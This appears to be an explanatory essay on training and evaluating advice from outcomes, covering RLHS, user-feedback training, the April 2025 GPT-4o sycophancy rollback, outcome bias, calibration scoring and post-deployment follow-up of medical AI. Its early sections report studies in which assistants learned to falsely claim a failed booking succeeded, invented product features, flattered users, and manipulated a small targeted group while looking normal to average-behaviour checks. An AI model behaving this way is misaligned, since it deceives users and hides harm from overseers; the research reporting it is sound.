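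### Judging advice after a simulated result

A developer could wait for real results, but that is slow, and some people would come to harm by following bad advice in the meantime. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, simulated the results instead. (RLHS stands for "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation".)

In the main experiment, a chatbot advises a shopper who is choosing between three products, such as televisions. The chatbot has a list of each product's price and eight features, but the shopper has to ask about them. The shopper needs one particular feature, such as 8K resolution. Buying a product without it gives a utility of −1, and buying nothing gives 0. For a suitable product, the utility is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,500 when another suitable product costs $1,200 gives 0.8.

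A larger language model simulated the shoppers and rated the chatbot's answers, producing 10,000 comparisons for training. In ordinary training, it compared the answers without being shown how the purchase turned out. In RLHS, it was first shown whether the product met the shopper's need.

Ordinary training produced an average rating of 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, and an average utility of −0.71. With RLHS, the average rating was 0.41, but utility rose to 0.18. In one example, the chatbot that had received ordinary training falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution. Ordinary training also raised ratings and lowered utility when the chatbot recommended restaurants or online courses.

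The researchers then tested two chatbots by having 200 people each use one to shop for imaginary products. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy. Those who bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, rated the chatbot again, and chose whether to keep the product or return it.

| | Ordinary training | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
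| Rating after the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first row would have no reason to prefer the better chatbot. The second rating is more informative, but people who bought nothing learned nothing more. If the chatbot talked a shopper out of buying a suitable television, the shopper would never find out, much as a lender never finds out that a borrower they refused would have repaid.

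### When the simulation is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that RLHS can work even with an inaccurate simulation. The simulated result depends on what the shopper buys, not on how attractively the chatbot described it, so exaggeration alone is not rewarded. When they used the chatbot's own, smaller model to simulate results, utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far better than the −0.71 from ordinary training.

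Whether a television has 8K resolution is fairly easy to simulate from its description, but the results of legal advice are harder. Suppose a simulation wrongly assumes that 80% of leases allow the tenant to leave. Leaving then appears to be worth $400 on average (0.8 × $1,000 − 0.2 × $2,000), so training would favour an assistant that recommends it, and real tenants would lose $800 on average. Training on the simulation would improve on ordinary ratings in one way, because the assistant would gain nothing by making the tenant more confident than she needs to be to leave. Its advice would still be bad.

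The simulation also has to cover enough time. Liang and colleagues prove that the longer the simulated period, the closer judgments get to those of a rater who sees every consequence. If each month matters 90% as much as the one before, a rater who sees the first year could miss 28% of the possible total benefit (0.9 to the twelfth power), and one who sees two years could miss 8%. For a career change, even two years may not be enough. They acknowledge that complex decisions with several stages will need more elaborate simulations.

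### Training directly on users' reactions

Developers can train on free, continuous feedback from users instead of ratings from paid annotators. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the possible effects of this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using language models to simulate the users.

In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. The users couldn't see this and tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned an error. Trained on these ratings, the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. A real traveller might find out there was no booking only at the airport, long after rating the conversation.

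In another setting, only 2% of the simulated users would reward harmful answers. The model learned to recognise these users from clues in the conversation and behaved normally with everyone else, so a check of average behaviour could easily miss the problem. Adding safety examples to the training, or using another model to filter out bad conversations, helped in some settings but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. These experiments show what training can do when some users reward bad behaviour, but not how many real users would reward it.

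*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's messages would get a heart emoji from users. Meta then trained versions of the chatbot with different weights on this prediction. The version with the highest weight got 28% more hearts than the one trained without the prediction, but scored worse on helpfulness and safety. Too much weight could also produce repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

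Meta's researchers chose hearts partly because they correlated with continued use. When hearts made up 10 percentage points more of a person's first-day reactions, the odds that the person was still using the chatbot in the second week were 8% higher. But people can keep using an assistant that has harmed them, as the tenant might do every day until her landlord sends the bill.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

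In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the model's memory and more recent data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the problem worse. The company called this an early assessment and did not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

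OpenAI's tests before the release generally looked good, but none of them specifically tracked sycophancy. The company also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the training, so if flattery earned approval in training, it would probably earn approval in the trial too. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

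Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. But OpenAI's tests didn't measure sycophancy.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to block a release over behaviour problems even if user trials look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. Long-term satisfaction is probably closer to the result, but people can stay satisfied with bad advice if they never trace the harm back to it. Neither statement describes a way to find out whether advice worked.

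OpenAI noticed the model's flattery within about two days of completing the release. Users can see flattery in the conversation itself, but if the update had made the model worse at legal advice, they might not have known for months.

### How ratings change after people act

Some evidence from real conversations suggests that people rate advice differently once they have acted on it. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude had rated, looking for ones that could lead users to false beliefs, to value judgments they didn't really hold, or to actions that conflicted with their values. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. But when there were signs that users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had written for them, ratings were well below average.

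We would expect this pattern if people rate advice by its expected benefit and later find out that it didn't help. But the researchers often identified the second group by users' expressions of regret, so low ratings were almost guaranteed. Users who had adopted false beliefs were an important exception and still rated the conversations above average. Asking people again later doesn't help if they haven't discovered that the advice was wrong.

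Experiments can measure later effects without relying on what users notice. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), users' mood was about 2.5 percentage points better with an AI that sought a relationship with them than with one that avoided it. The benefit faded over repeated sessions, and the researchers found no improvement in longer-term psychosocial health.

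### Advice that can and can't be checked at once

Code is much easier to check. When an assistant writes a function, the model's developers can run tests within seconds and reward the model only if the code passes. In mathematics, they can check the model's answer when a problem has a known solution. This kind of training is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Tests can miss faults that appear when people use the program, but their results don't depend on how confidently the assistant explains its code.

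Advice on health, law and careers can rarely be tested against its results. A patient who follows an assistant's advice about back pain may get better because of the advice or because the pain would have gone away anyway. A legal dispute can take years and end in a private settlement. Someone who turns down a job never learns how it would have gone.

An assistant that writes excellent code may therefore have had much less training on results in law or medicine, and users can't tell this from how fluently it answers. The harm may differ between subjects, though. Anthropic reported potentially disempowering patterns in about 5.6% of conversations about health, 3% of those about law and government, under 1% of those about education and careers, and close to zero for software development.

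### Training on later results

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) extended training on results to public events. They gave a language model news published before a certain date and asked for the probability p of a later event, such as an election result. The outcomes were already known when they trained the model, but dated from after its original training data ended. The reward was ln(p) if the event occurred and ln(1 − p) if it didn't.

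This reward discourages false confidence. If events of a certain kind happen 60% of the time, an assistant that always answers 90% gets an average reward of about −0.98, while one that answers 60% gets −0.67. An assistant trained this way on the outcomes of leases would do best by telling the tenant that her chance was 40%.

The researchers trained the model on 5,120 questions and tested it on 293 others from the forecasting site Metaculus. Before training, its Brier score, the average squared error of its probabilities, was 0.247, hardly better than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%. Training lowered the score to 0.179 and reduced the average calibration error from about 22 percentage points to 10. The trained model also did better than one from the same family with seven times as many parameters.

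The method works because the outcomes are public and the forecasts don't affect them. Personal advice usually meets neither condition. The tenant's result, for example, is private and depends on what she does after reading the answer.

A simulation can show what would have happened after a different decision. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) describes a simulated business in which researchers can return to a chosen morning and let a model continue in four different ways, with the same history and the same random events. A real business can't be rerun this way, but a model that learns from a simulated one, like a model trained with RLHS, can only learn what the simulation represents accurately.

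Evaluations can also use either predicted or actual results. *MedPI* (2026), a test of medical conversations, includes a score for "potential clinical outcomes", a judgment about what might happen to a patient. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) instead reports a randomised trial that tracked students' wellbeing over time. Compared with the control group, students who had the AI became slightly less lonely and felt a slightly stronger sense of belonging. The standardised effects were only 0.03 to 0.04, so a trial needs many participants to detect them.

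### What it costs to follow users

To find out what happened to the tenant, the developer would have to keep her conversation, connect it to her identity and contact her months later. For health advice, it might need a user's medical records. Advice with the most serious consequences is often the most private. Results can also involve other people. If a developer asks a user whether a message saved their relationship, it collects information about a partner who never agreed to it.

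Companies have good reasons to limit this. Anthropic keeps Claude conversations for a limited period, and privacy restrictions confined Sharma and colleagues to single conversations, so they often couldn't tell whether people had acted on the advice, let alone whether it had worked.

Developers can instead follow volunteers over time. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked to an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. But close tracking takes a lot of effort from participants. Those in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), an experiment on giving up AI assistants, had to complete a survey at the start, eleven daily surveys and another at the end, and were invited to take a further survey two weeks later. People who agree to this may differ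 from ordinary users, and two weeks is too short to see the results of most legal or career advice.

### The case for ratings

Ratings are often the only signal available in large numbers. Han and colleagues found that only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages got a heart, but at that rate a billion messages would still produce about a million hearts. They also argue that paid annotators don't represent the people who use the chatbot. For some requests, such as one for a funnier birthday message, the result is mostly whether the user likes the response, which they can judge immediately. OpenAI also points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

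Real outcomes depend partly on luck, so a developer who saw only a few tenants' results might conclude that the confident advice was good.

Developers can also interpret reactions more carefully. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) studies a small model that learns from users' reactions while it works. Another model checks whether each reaction is a clear verdict on the result. Silence, hedging and thanks for the effort don't count. This should remove some misleading praise, but it can't correct a clear verdict from someone who doesn't yet know the advice was wrong.

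It seems sensible for developers to keep using ratings but check whether they predict results for each kind of advice by following up with a smaller group of volunteers. If 1,000 volunteers report back on legal advice and 70% say it worked, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, though the percentage may be different for other users. Where early ratings don't predict results, developers can give them less weight in training.

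The developer would have to repeat this check after each round of training. In the human study by Liang and colleagues, immediate ratings were significantly correlated with utility for the RLHS chatbot (p = 0.0005), but not for the chatbot with ordinary training (p = 0.47). This suggests that ratings can stop predicting results once a developer trains a model to maximise those ratings.

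## Designing feedback that people can learn from

Ratings collected before the result exists can reward bad advice, but people can also learn the wrong lesson from results, because a decision's result doesn't always reflect its quality. Someone who judges a practice only by how it worked last time will end up abandoning some good practices and keeping some bad ones.

### Outcome bias

A 55-year-old man has a heart condition that causes chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from age 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His doctor decides to go ahead. On these figures, the operation adds nearly four years of life on average (0.92 × 15 years is 13.8, against 10 years without it), whatever happens to this man.

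In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave this case to 20 students, who rated the doctor's decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died. The students knew the odds in both versions, so they learned nothing new about the decision from the death. This is outcome bias, letting the result change one's judgment of a decision when one already knows everything the decision-maker knew.

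Each student rated both versions of every case, and many said they remembered and repeated their earlier answer, so the experiment may have understated the effect. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. Ratings of the two versions differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, a large effect. Even among people who said the outcome should not count, the difference was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 1.08), so telling reviewers to ignore the outcome is unlikely to be enough.

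Hindsight bias is a separate problem. In experiments that Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people who knew how a situation had ended overestimated how likely that ending had seemed to people who didn't know. Hindsight bias changes how probable the outcome seems to have been, whereas outcome bias appears even when everyone knows that the risk was 8%. People reviewing a death at a hospital can easily show both biases.

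Outcomes still have legitimate uses. Baron and Hershey point out that a reviewer often doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, so a bad result can be a reasonable clue that the decision was bad. Reviewers can also use outcomes to correct the probabilities behind later decisions. One death is almost no evidence about whether 8% is the right death rate for a surgeon, but 60 deaths in 300 operations would show that it is far too low.

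### Noise and small samples

Noise is the part of a result that comes from chance, and it makes a handful of outcomes a poor guide to anyone's skill. Suppose one doctor decides wrongly in 10% of cases and another in 15%. A hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference, using a test that would report a difference only 5% of the time if there were none. The number of cases it needs from each doctor is

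(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.15 − 0.10)²,

or about 680. (The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%.) At 20 such decisions a week, that takes about eight months, even if every result comes back. With only 20 cases each, the worse doctor would make fewer errors than the better one about 23% of the time, and they would tie another 17% of the time. Large differences show up much sooner. About 60 cases each are enough to tell an error rate of 10% from one of 30%.

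The psychologist Berndt Brehmer argued in 1980 that we shouldn't expect people to improve with experience in settings like this, where the available clues predict the outcome only some of the time. He argued that people's biases keep them from using the information in their experience.

One such bias is to give up a good rule because it sometimes fails. *Learning From Feedback* (Hogarth, Gibbs and colleagues, 1991) describes an experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen in which participants received a rule that would have given them the right answer 70% of the time. Those with an incentive to do well were more willing to abandon the rule, and so did worse than those without an incentive. A doctor with a model that is right 70% of the time could make the same mistake. If she can't do better than that on her own, overruling the model after each of its errors will only make her less accurate.

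Brehmer's argument can be taken too far. Soyer and Hogarth's book *The Myth of Experience* (2020) likewise warns that experience is often misleading. Grüning and Krueger's review of it, *The Experience Heuristic* (2021), argues that people can also have valid experience and trust it too little. The review also criticizes the book for offering little guidance on how to turn a wicked environment, where feedback is poor or misleading, into a kind one.

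### What trials of feedback have found

Feedback helps on average, but it often does harm. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined 607 effect sizes based on 23,663 observations. Feedback improved performance by an average of 0.41 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 66th, but more than a third of the interventions made performance worse. Neither sampling error nor whether the feedback was positive or negative explained this.

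Part of the reason may be that feedback shifts people's attention from how to do the task to how well they are doing. Hogarth and colleagues tested a version of this idea in five experiments. Participants repeatedly saw one number and chose another, then received points without being told the scoring formula. The formula was 500 − a × (error)², so a larger a meant harsher scoring. An error of 50 scored 475 points when a was 0.01 but −750 when it was 0.5.

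In a laboratory task that involved choosing numbers, people did best under moderately harsh scoring. Very lenient scoring gives good and bad choices nearly the same points, so people can learn little from it. Under very harsh scoring, almost everything looks like failure, so people keep changing strategy and may discard one that works. Incentives improved performance when scoring was lenient but not when it was harsh. When the researchers removed the discouraging effects of harsh scoring, people performed better the harsher the scoring was. These results suggest that feedback should distinguish finely between better and worse decisions without treating every shortfall as a failure, although the task was very different from treating patients.

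Medicine has by far the most trials of feedback in working conditions. In audit and feedback, somebody measures what health professionals do, compares it with a standard and gives them the results. *Audit and feedback*, a 2026 review by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, covers 292 randomised trials up to June 2020. In the 177 studies that compared feedback with no feedback on yes-or-no measures, the median gain was 2.7 percentage points, and the middle half of the results ranged from no gain to 8.6 points. An average weighted towards larger samples was 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2). If doctors followed a guideline for 60% of their patients, a 6.2-point gain would bring them to about 66%.

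These trials measure whether professionals did what experts recommend, such as prescribing the right drug, not whether patients got better. They are therefore good evidence about feedback on practice, but only indirect evidence about outcome feedback. The trials also often combined feedback with other interventions, most commonly training, and 39% of the studies had a high risk of bias.

The Cochrane review found that feedback had larger effects when the data concerned an individual's own practice, when the comparison was with top performers or a benchmark, and when it came with an action plan. Comparing people with the average of their peers made no significant difference, perhaps because about half of them would conclude that they are already doing well enough. Repeated feedback was unexpectedly associated with smaller effects. Most of these findings come from comparisons between trials,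 which may have differed in other ways too. Trials that directly compared two kinds of feedback favour comparing people with their peers over making no comparison, and also support drawing attention to the most important clinical problems.

### Writing down a forecast and a reason

A doctor who writes down a probability before the outcome can't later misremember how sure she was. The forecast should name an event, a deadline and the planned action, as in "a 10% chance that she returns within 72 hours if I send her home". A sentence explaining her reasoning helps the doctor see which belief to reconsider when the result arrives. For example, if the patient returns because she couldn't afford her medicine, the doctor's reading of the scan may still have been sound.

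The experiments on hindsight give a good reason to record forecasts, but they don't show that recording them improves later decisions. Weather forecasters, who give probabilities and soon see what happens, are well calibrated, according to a textbook cited earlier, but they also have good models and a great deal of practice. The US intelligence research agency IARPA sponsored the best-known forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. The winning project combined scoring with training, teamwork and the selection of its best forecasters, so its success can't be credited to feedback alone either.

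A randomised experiment with 125 Dutch medical interns, *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, gives more direct evidence. The interns diagnosed 20 chest X-rays. One group got no feedback, a second learned whether each diagnosis was right, and a third also learned why the correct diagnosis was correct. All then diagnosed 10 more without feedback. The R² between confidence and accuracy, which would be 1 if confidence tracked accuracy perfectly, was 0.05 in the first group, 0.12 in the second and 0.19 in the third. Confidence was a weak guide to accuracy even in the best group, and the test followed immediately, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gain lasts.

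### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score for a probability forecast is (p − o)², where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Over many forecasts, people can expect their best average score if they report the probabilities they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 70% expects a score of 0.21 by saying so and 0.25 by claiming 90%.

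People can't tell from a single average what to change, so feedback should also include a calibration table. Suppose a doctor forecasts whether each of 100 patients will need readmission.

| Stated probability | Patients | Readmitted | Observed share | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 14 | 70% | 0.25 |
| 60% | 30 | 15 | 50% | 0.26 |
| 20% | 50 | 10 | 20% | 0.16 |
| All | 100 | 39 | 39% | 0.208 |

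The doctor seems overconfident when she says 90%. If those forecasts were calibrated, she would see 14 or fewer readmissions only about 1% of the time. The 60% row is much weaker evidence, since a calibrated forecaster would see 15 or fewer about 18% of the time. She might reasonably start saying 75% or 80% when she feels like saying 90%, and keep her other forecasts as they are until she has more cases.

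Perfect calibration would improve her score only slightly, from 0.208 to 0.197. Most of her advantage comes from distinguishing high-risk patients from low-risk ones. A colleague who gave every patient a 39% chance would be perfectly calibrated and score 0.238, but those forecasts would not help anyone decide whom to follow up.

Brier scores also depend on the patients. In a clinic where 2% of patients need readmission, someone who always predicts 2% scores about 0.02 without knowing anything about individual patients. Setting that score against the 0.208 isn't a fair comparison, so a hospital should compare forecasters only on the same cases or very similar ones. If the AI also gives probabilities, the hospital can score the doctor and the AI on the same patients.

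### Delivering results by default

Doctors often miss results that they have to look for. In many hospitals, one doctor looks after a group of patients for a week or two and then hands them over to another. Bowen, Chiovaro and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring current physicians' failure to communicate clinical feedback back to transferring physicians*, interviewed 38 doctors at two US teaching hospitals about 618 patients they had taken over roughly four days earlier. The new doctor had been in touch with the previous one about only 17% of the patients. In 169 cases the new doctor had changed the diagnosis or the treatment plan, and in 119 of these the previous doctor heard nothing.

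The previous doctor may have looked up some of these patients, and some conversations may have happened later. But at this rate a doctor would have to hand over about 4,000 patients to hear about 680 of them, and those 680 would not be typical. When Bowen and colleagues considered several possible influences together, a request for news made the odds of contact about 22 times as high, although the uncertainty is wide (8 to 59). A changed plan did not make contact significantly more likely. Asking at the handover takes almost no effort, so doctors might as well do it, but someone still has to remember.

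Emergency doctors have even less contact with their patients afterwards. In *A Patient Outcomes–Driven Feedback Platform for Emergency Medicine Clinicians*, Strauss, Morgan and colleagues (2022) watched doctors write down patients' telephone numbers and carry lists in their pockets. One doctor said this allowed them to follow only a couple of patients per shift. In *Patient handover between ambulance crew and healthcare professionals in Icelandic emergency departments*, ambulance crews said they wanted feedback from hospital doctors, but that little or no time would be set aside for it.

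Strauss and colleagues built a tool called LOOP, which uses hospital records to match outcomes with the emergency clinicians who treated the patients. It reports deaths in hospital, moves to a higher level of care within 24 hours of leaving the emergency department, and returns within 72 hours of discharge. The team chose these events because doctors wanted to know about them and the records captured them reliably. Twelve doctors tried the tool. They said outcomes were "not easy" to obtain before LOOP and "very easy" with it, and rated their willingness to recommend it at 9.5 out of 10. The study didn't test whether LOOP improves decisions, and a tool that doctors must open can go unused. A short weekly message would come closer to giving doctors the same information by default, but these studies didn't compare the two.

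### Including uneventful cases and totals

The emergency doctors told Strauss and colleagues that when they did get news of their patients, it was mostly bad. Suppose a doctor sends home 1,000 patients and 30 return within three days. If she hears about those 30 but not the other 970, she may conclude that she discharges people too readily, although 97% didn't come back. Feedback should therefore cover all patients, including those for whom she decided to do nothing. LOOP makes this possible by listing every patient a doctor has seen in the past 30 days.

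An uneventful record doesn't always mean a good outcome. A patient could go to a different hospital or die at home, and a tool that relies on one hospital's records could miss either event. Some outcomes appear only if someone acts, such as by doing a biopsy or approving a loan. For these decisions, the organisation may need to check or approve some cases at random.

People need totals as well as single cases. The 30 returns can show the doctor what went wrong, such as the same kind of scan being misread for several patients, while the total shows how often this happens. A death that dominates a case conference may be the only one in 2,000 similar decisions. If those at the conference then introduce a test for everyone, they should also consider how it will affect the other 1,999.

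The logic of sampling gives a strong reason to show professionals uneventful cases and totals, but there is little evidence that this changes what they do.

### Reviewing the decision before learning the outcome

People let outcomes influence how they judge decisions even when they believe they shouldn't, so a reviewer should judge the decision before considering its outcome. Here is one way to run such a review.

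1. Someone removes the outcome from the file and leaves everything the decision-maker knew at the time, including any AI advice.
2. The reviewer rates the decision and writes down how likely each outcome seemed.
3. The reviewer sees the outcome.
4. The reviewer may add what the outcome revealed, such as a test that the decision-maker could have ordered, but doesn't change the rating.

The experiments on outcome bias suggest this procedure but didn't test it. It also has a practical weakness, because colleagues who review a case often know who died. An outside reviewer would be less likely to know.

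The choice of cases to review also matters. As Baron and Hershey observe, we don't usually set up commissions of inquiry into decisions that turn out well. A hospital that reviews only deaths will never examine a reckless operation that happened to succeed. It could instead review ten deaths and ten randomly chosen successes, with the outcomes hidden. The mix would make it harder for reviewers to guess how each case ended.

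### Sending results to people who can change the practice

Results are useful only to someone who can act on them. If an AI system for reading scans often misses blood clots in pregnant patients, each doctor can learn to distrust it for these patients, but only the person who chooses the hospital's software can protect every doctor's patients at once. That person needs the results grouped by type of patient, while each doctor needs the results of her own cases.

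Cochrane found that action plans and support were associated with larger effects, which fits this principle. A doctor who learns only that she prescribes too many antibiotics has to work out for herself what to do. A colleague she trusts could suggest a specific alternative for each of the three complaints that account for most of her prescriptions.

Cochrane found that individual data work better than team data, but each individual has fewer cases. Small samples are much less of a problem when the data concern practice. If one doctor orders a recommended test for 95% of patients and another doctor orders it for 60%, about two dozen cases from each are enough to show the difference, because luck has little to do with whether a doctor orders a test. Luck affects patient outcomes much more, so for these the hospital can show doctors their own cases but pool the totals. Thirty-four doctors with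 20 cases each supply the 680 cases needed for one side of a comparison between two practices, although one doctor's 20 cases would be too few to show a difference.

### Showing judgment, advice and outcome side by side

To learn from decisions she made with AI advice, a doctor needs to see what she thought before the advice, as well as her final decision and its outcome. Suppose she and a model disagree in 40 cases about whether the patient has a particular disease, and the hospital later finds out the answer in all 40.

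| | AI was right | Doctor's first judgment was right |
|---|---|---|
| She adopted the AI's answer | 15 | 10 |
| She kept her own answer | 3 | 12 |

Her final decision was right in 27 of the 40 cases. She would have been right in 18 if she had always followed the AI, and in 22 if she had always kept her own view, so she uses the advice well overall. But in 10 of the 22 cases where her own view was correct, she gave it up. If most of those ten patients were elderly, for example, she might be deferring too readily to the AI about older people. Ten cases are too few to prove that, but she can watch for it in future decisions.

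A record of only the final decisions would show 27 right and 13 wrong, but not that ten of the 13 errors came from following the AI. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who saw the right answer after each conversation learned which adviser to follow, though they couldn't spot its first mistake. A list of individual disagreements could help people spot such mistakes by showing where the AI tends to fail. An experiment could test this proposal by giving some doctors the full table and others only their overall accuracy.

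Such a table also creates a new risk of outcome bias. In Baron and Hershey's experiments with gambles, people thought worse of a choice when the rejected option turned out well. A doctor who overrules the AI and turns out to be wrong will probably look careless, even if she had a good reason. Reviewers should therefore read her reason before they learn whether she or the AI was right.

### What feedback costs

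The most obvious drawback of this feedback is the time it takes. If writing a forecast and a reason takes half a minute, a doctor who sees 20 patients in a shift spends ten minutes writing them. She could write them for a random fifth of her patients in two minutes, but she would then need five times as many shifts to collect the same number of forecasts. Collecting outcomes also takes work. For LOOP, analysts had to write code that matched patients to clinicians, and a clinician had to help check it against the records.

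Feedback can also make people too cautious. Just as loan officers can lower their default rate by refusing good borrowers, doctors can reduce the number of patients who return by admitting borderline cases that don't need a night in hospital. Showing the number of admissions next to the number of returns would make these extra admissions visible.

Some people will manipulate the measure. LOOP counts moves to a higher level of care within 24 hours, so a department could improve its figures by delaying a transfer past 24 hours, which might endanger the patient. Nothing suggests that this has happened. The temptation would be small while the figures only inform doctors, but would grow if bonuses or promotions depended on them. Forecasters can manipulate a Brier score more safely by choosing easy cases, which is one reason to select cases at random.

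When a system shows doctors what happened to their patients, managers can use the same data to judge the doctors. If managers rank doctors on 20 cases each, they will often punish bad luck. The doctors may then enter cautious probabilities and uninformative reasons, and the hospital loses the honest record that made learning possible. The record also exposes doctors to legal risk. A doctor may sensibly write "5% chance of a clot" and send the patient home, but if the patient dies, a court may conclude that the doctor knew of the danger and did nothing.

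A hospital can reduce these fears by showing individual results only to the person concerned and giving managers pooled totals. It can't promise that nobody else will ever see individual results, because a few doctors may be dangerous. A fair compromise would be to state in advance what triggers an independent review, such as an error rate that is very unlikely to be due to chance, and to use individual records only for these reviews and for each person's own feedback.

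### Accountability for outcomes or for process

Organisations can hold people responsible for what happened or for how they decided. Accountability for outcomes leaves people free to find better methods, and it is hard to satisfy with paperwork. It works well when results are quick, plentiful and hard to manipulate, as in weather forecasting. When results are slow and noisy, it rewards luck and encourages people to avoid any risk they could be blamed for.

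Reviewers can hold people accountable for their process from the first decision. They can check at once whether a doctor formed her own view before reading the AI's advice, considered the main alternatives and recorded a reason. Process accountability also protects people who decide well but are unlucky. Its weakness is that the approved process may be useless, like a hiring test that predicts nothing. Every doctor could tick a box saying she has "considered the AI recommendation" without any patient benefiting.

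It is fairer to judge an individual doctor mainly on process, because she makes too few decisions of any one kind for her results to be good evidence of her skill. The people who write the rules and choose the AI system affect thousands of decisions, enough for outcomes to show whether their choices work. They should therefore answer for pooled results, and change the process when doctors follow it and patients do no better. In practice, front-line staff often answer for bad results, while the people who write the rules answer only for whether staff complied.

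## Following up systems after deployment

The people who choose an AI system can answer for its results only if somebody collects them for as long as the system is in use. Tests before deployment aren't enough. Manufacturers evaluate many AI medical devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, according to the *Request For Public Comment* (2025) from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States. A good result on such a test doesn't guarantee that a device will keep working well once patients, equipment or clinical practice change.

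AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and choose the steps themselves, are even harder to test. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that nobody can list every sequence of actions an agent might take, and that most organisations that use agents lack the resources to test them thoroughly.

### The follow-up record

Suppose a hospital uses a model that estimates the risk that a spot on a lung scan is cancer. The hospital opens a record for every scan and keeps it open until someone knows the outcome.

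| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Case identifier | 48213, a code the hospital can link to the patient |
| Model version and settings | Version 3.2, alert at 10% risk |
| Advice | 4% risk, no further scan |
| Human decision | Doctor's own estimate was 15%; she overrode the advice because of the patient's smoking history |
| Action taken | Further scan ordered 4 May 2026; patient attended 2 June |
| Outcome and due date | Any lung cancer diagnosed by 4 May 2027 |
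| Source of the outcome | Hospital records, then the regional cancer registry |
| Owner | Head of chest radiology, who must respond within 14 days |

The hospital's software can fill in most of these fields. It should store the settings as well as the version, because lowering the alert threshold from 10% to 5% changes the advice even if the model stays the same. The decision and the action need separate fields because a doctor may order a scan that the patient never attends. The hospital also has to open a record when the model reports a low risk and nobody does anything.

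On the due date, the software looks for a diagnosis in the named source. If it can't determine what happened to a patient, it should list the outcome as missing instead of counting the patient as healthy. Suppose 200 outcomes are due in a month, and the hospital traces 180 patients and finds 6 missed cancers. The true rate of missed cancers could be anywhere from 3% to 13%, depending on the other 20 patients, so the monthly report should include the number of missing outcomes.

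The doctor receives the result for her own patient, and the owner receives totals for each model version. The owner has to reply in writing, even if only to explain why no change is needed. If the owner changes something, the record gets a new date for checking whether the change worked. Australia's welfare department had many tribunal decisions against Robodebt, but nobody had to respond to them as a group. Assigning ownership to a post is safer than assigning it to a named employee, who may leave before the results arrive.

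### When results take a year

If outcomes take 12 months to arrive, a new fault will not show up in them for a year. Suppose a hospital scans 200 patients a month, and doctors normally miss a cancer in 2% of them. On 1 January a software update raises this to 4%. The 12-month results for January's patients start to arrive the following January. The hospital then needs results for about 480 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, which takes more than two months. By that time doctors have used the faulty version for about 2,880 patients (12 × 200 + 480) and missed about 58 more cancers than usual.

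A larger organisation collects the 480 results faster, but it also exposes more people to the faulty version while it waits. A hospital chain that scans 2,000 patients a month would have used that version on about 24,500 patients in that time.

A report that compares patients with different lengths of follow-up can hide the fault for even longer. Six weeks after the update, few of the cancers missed by the new version will have been diagnosed, so it will seem to miss almost none. The hospital should compare patients over the same length of follow-up. For example, it could count how many of January's patients were diagnosed with cancer within three months of an all-clear, and compare this with the three-month figure for earlier patients.

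Frequent updates also mean that results may come from a version no longer in use. If the vendor updates the model every three months, the January version will be four updates old when its results arrive a year later. If the hospital has kept the old scans, whose outcomes it now knows, it can run the current version on them to see whether it would miss the same cancers. However, some outcomes will reflect the treatment that followed the old version's advice.

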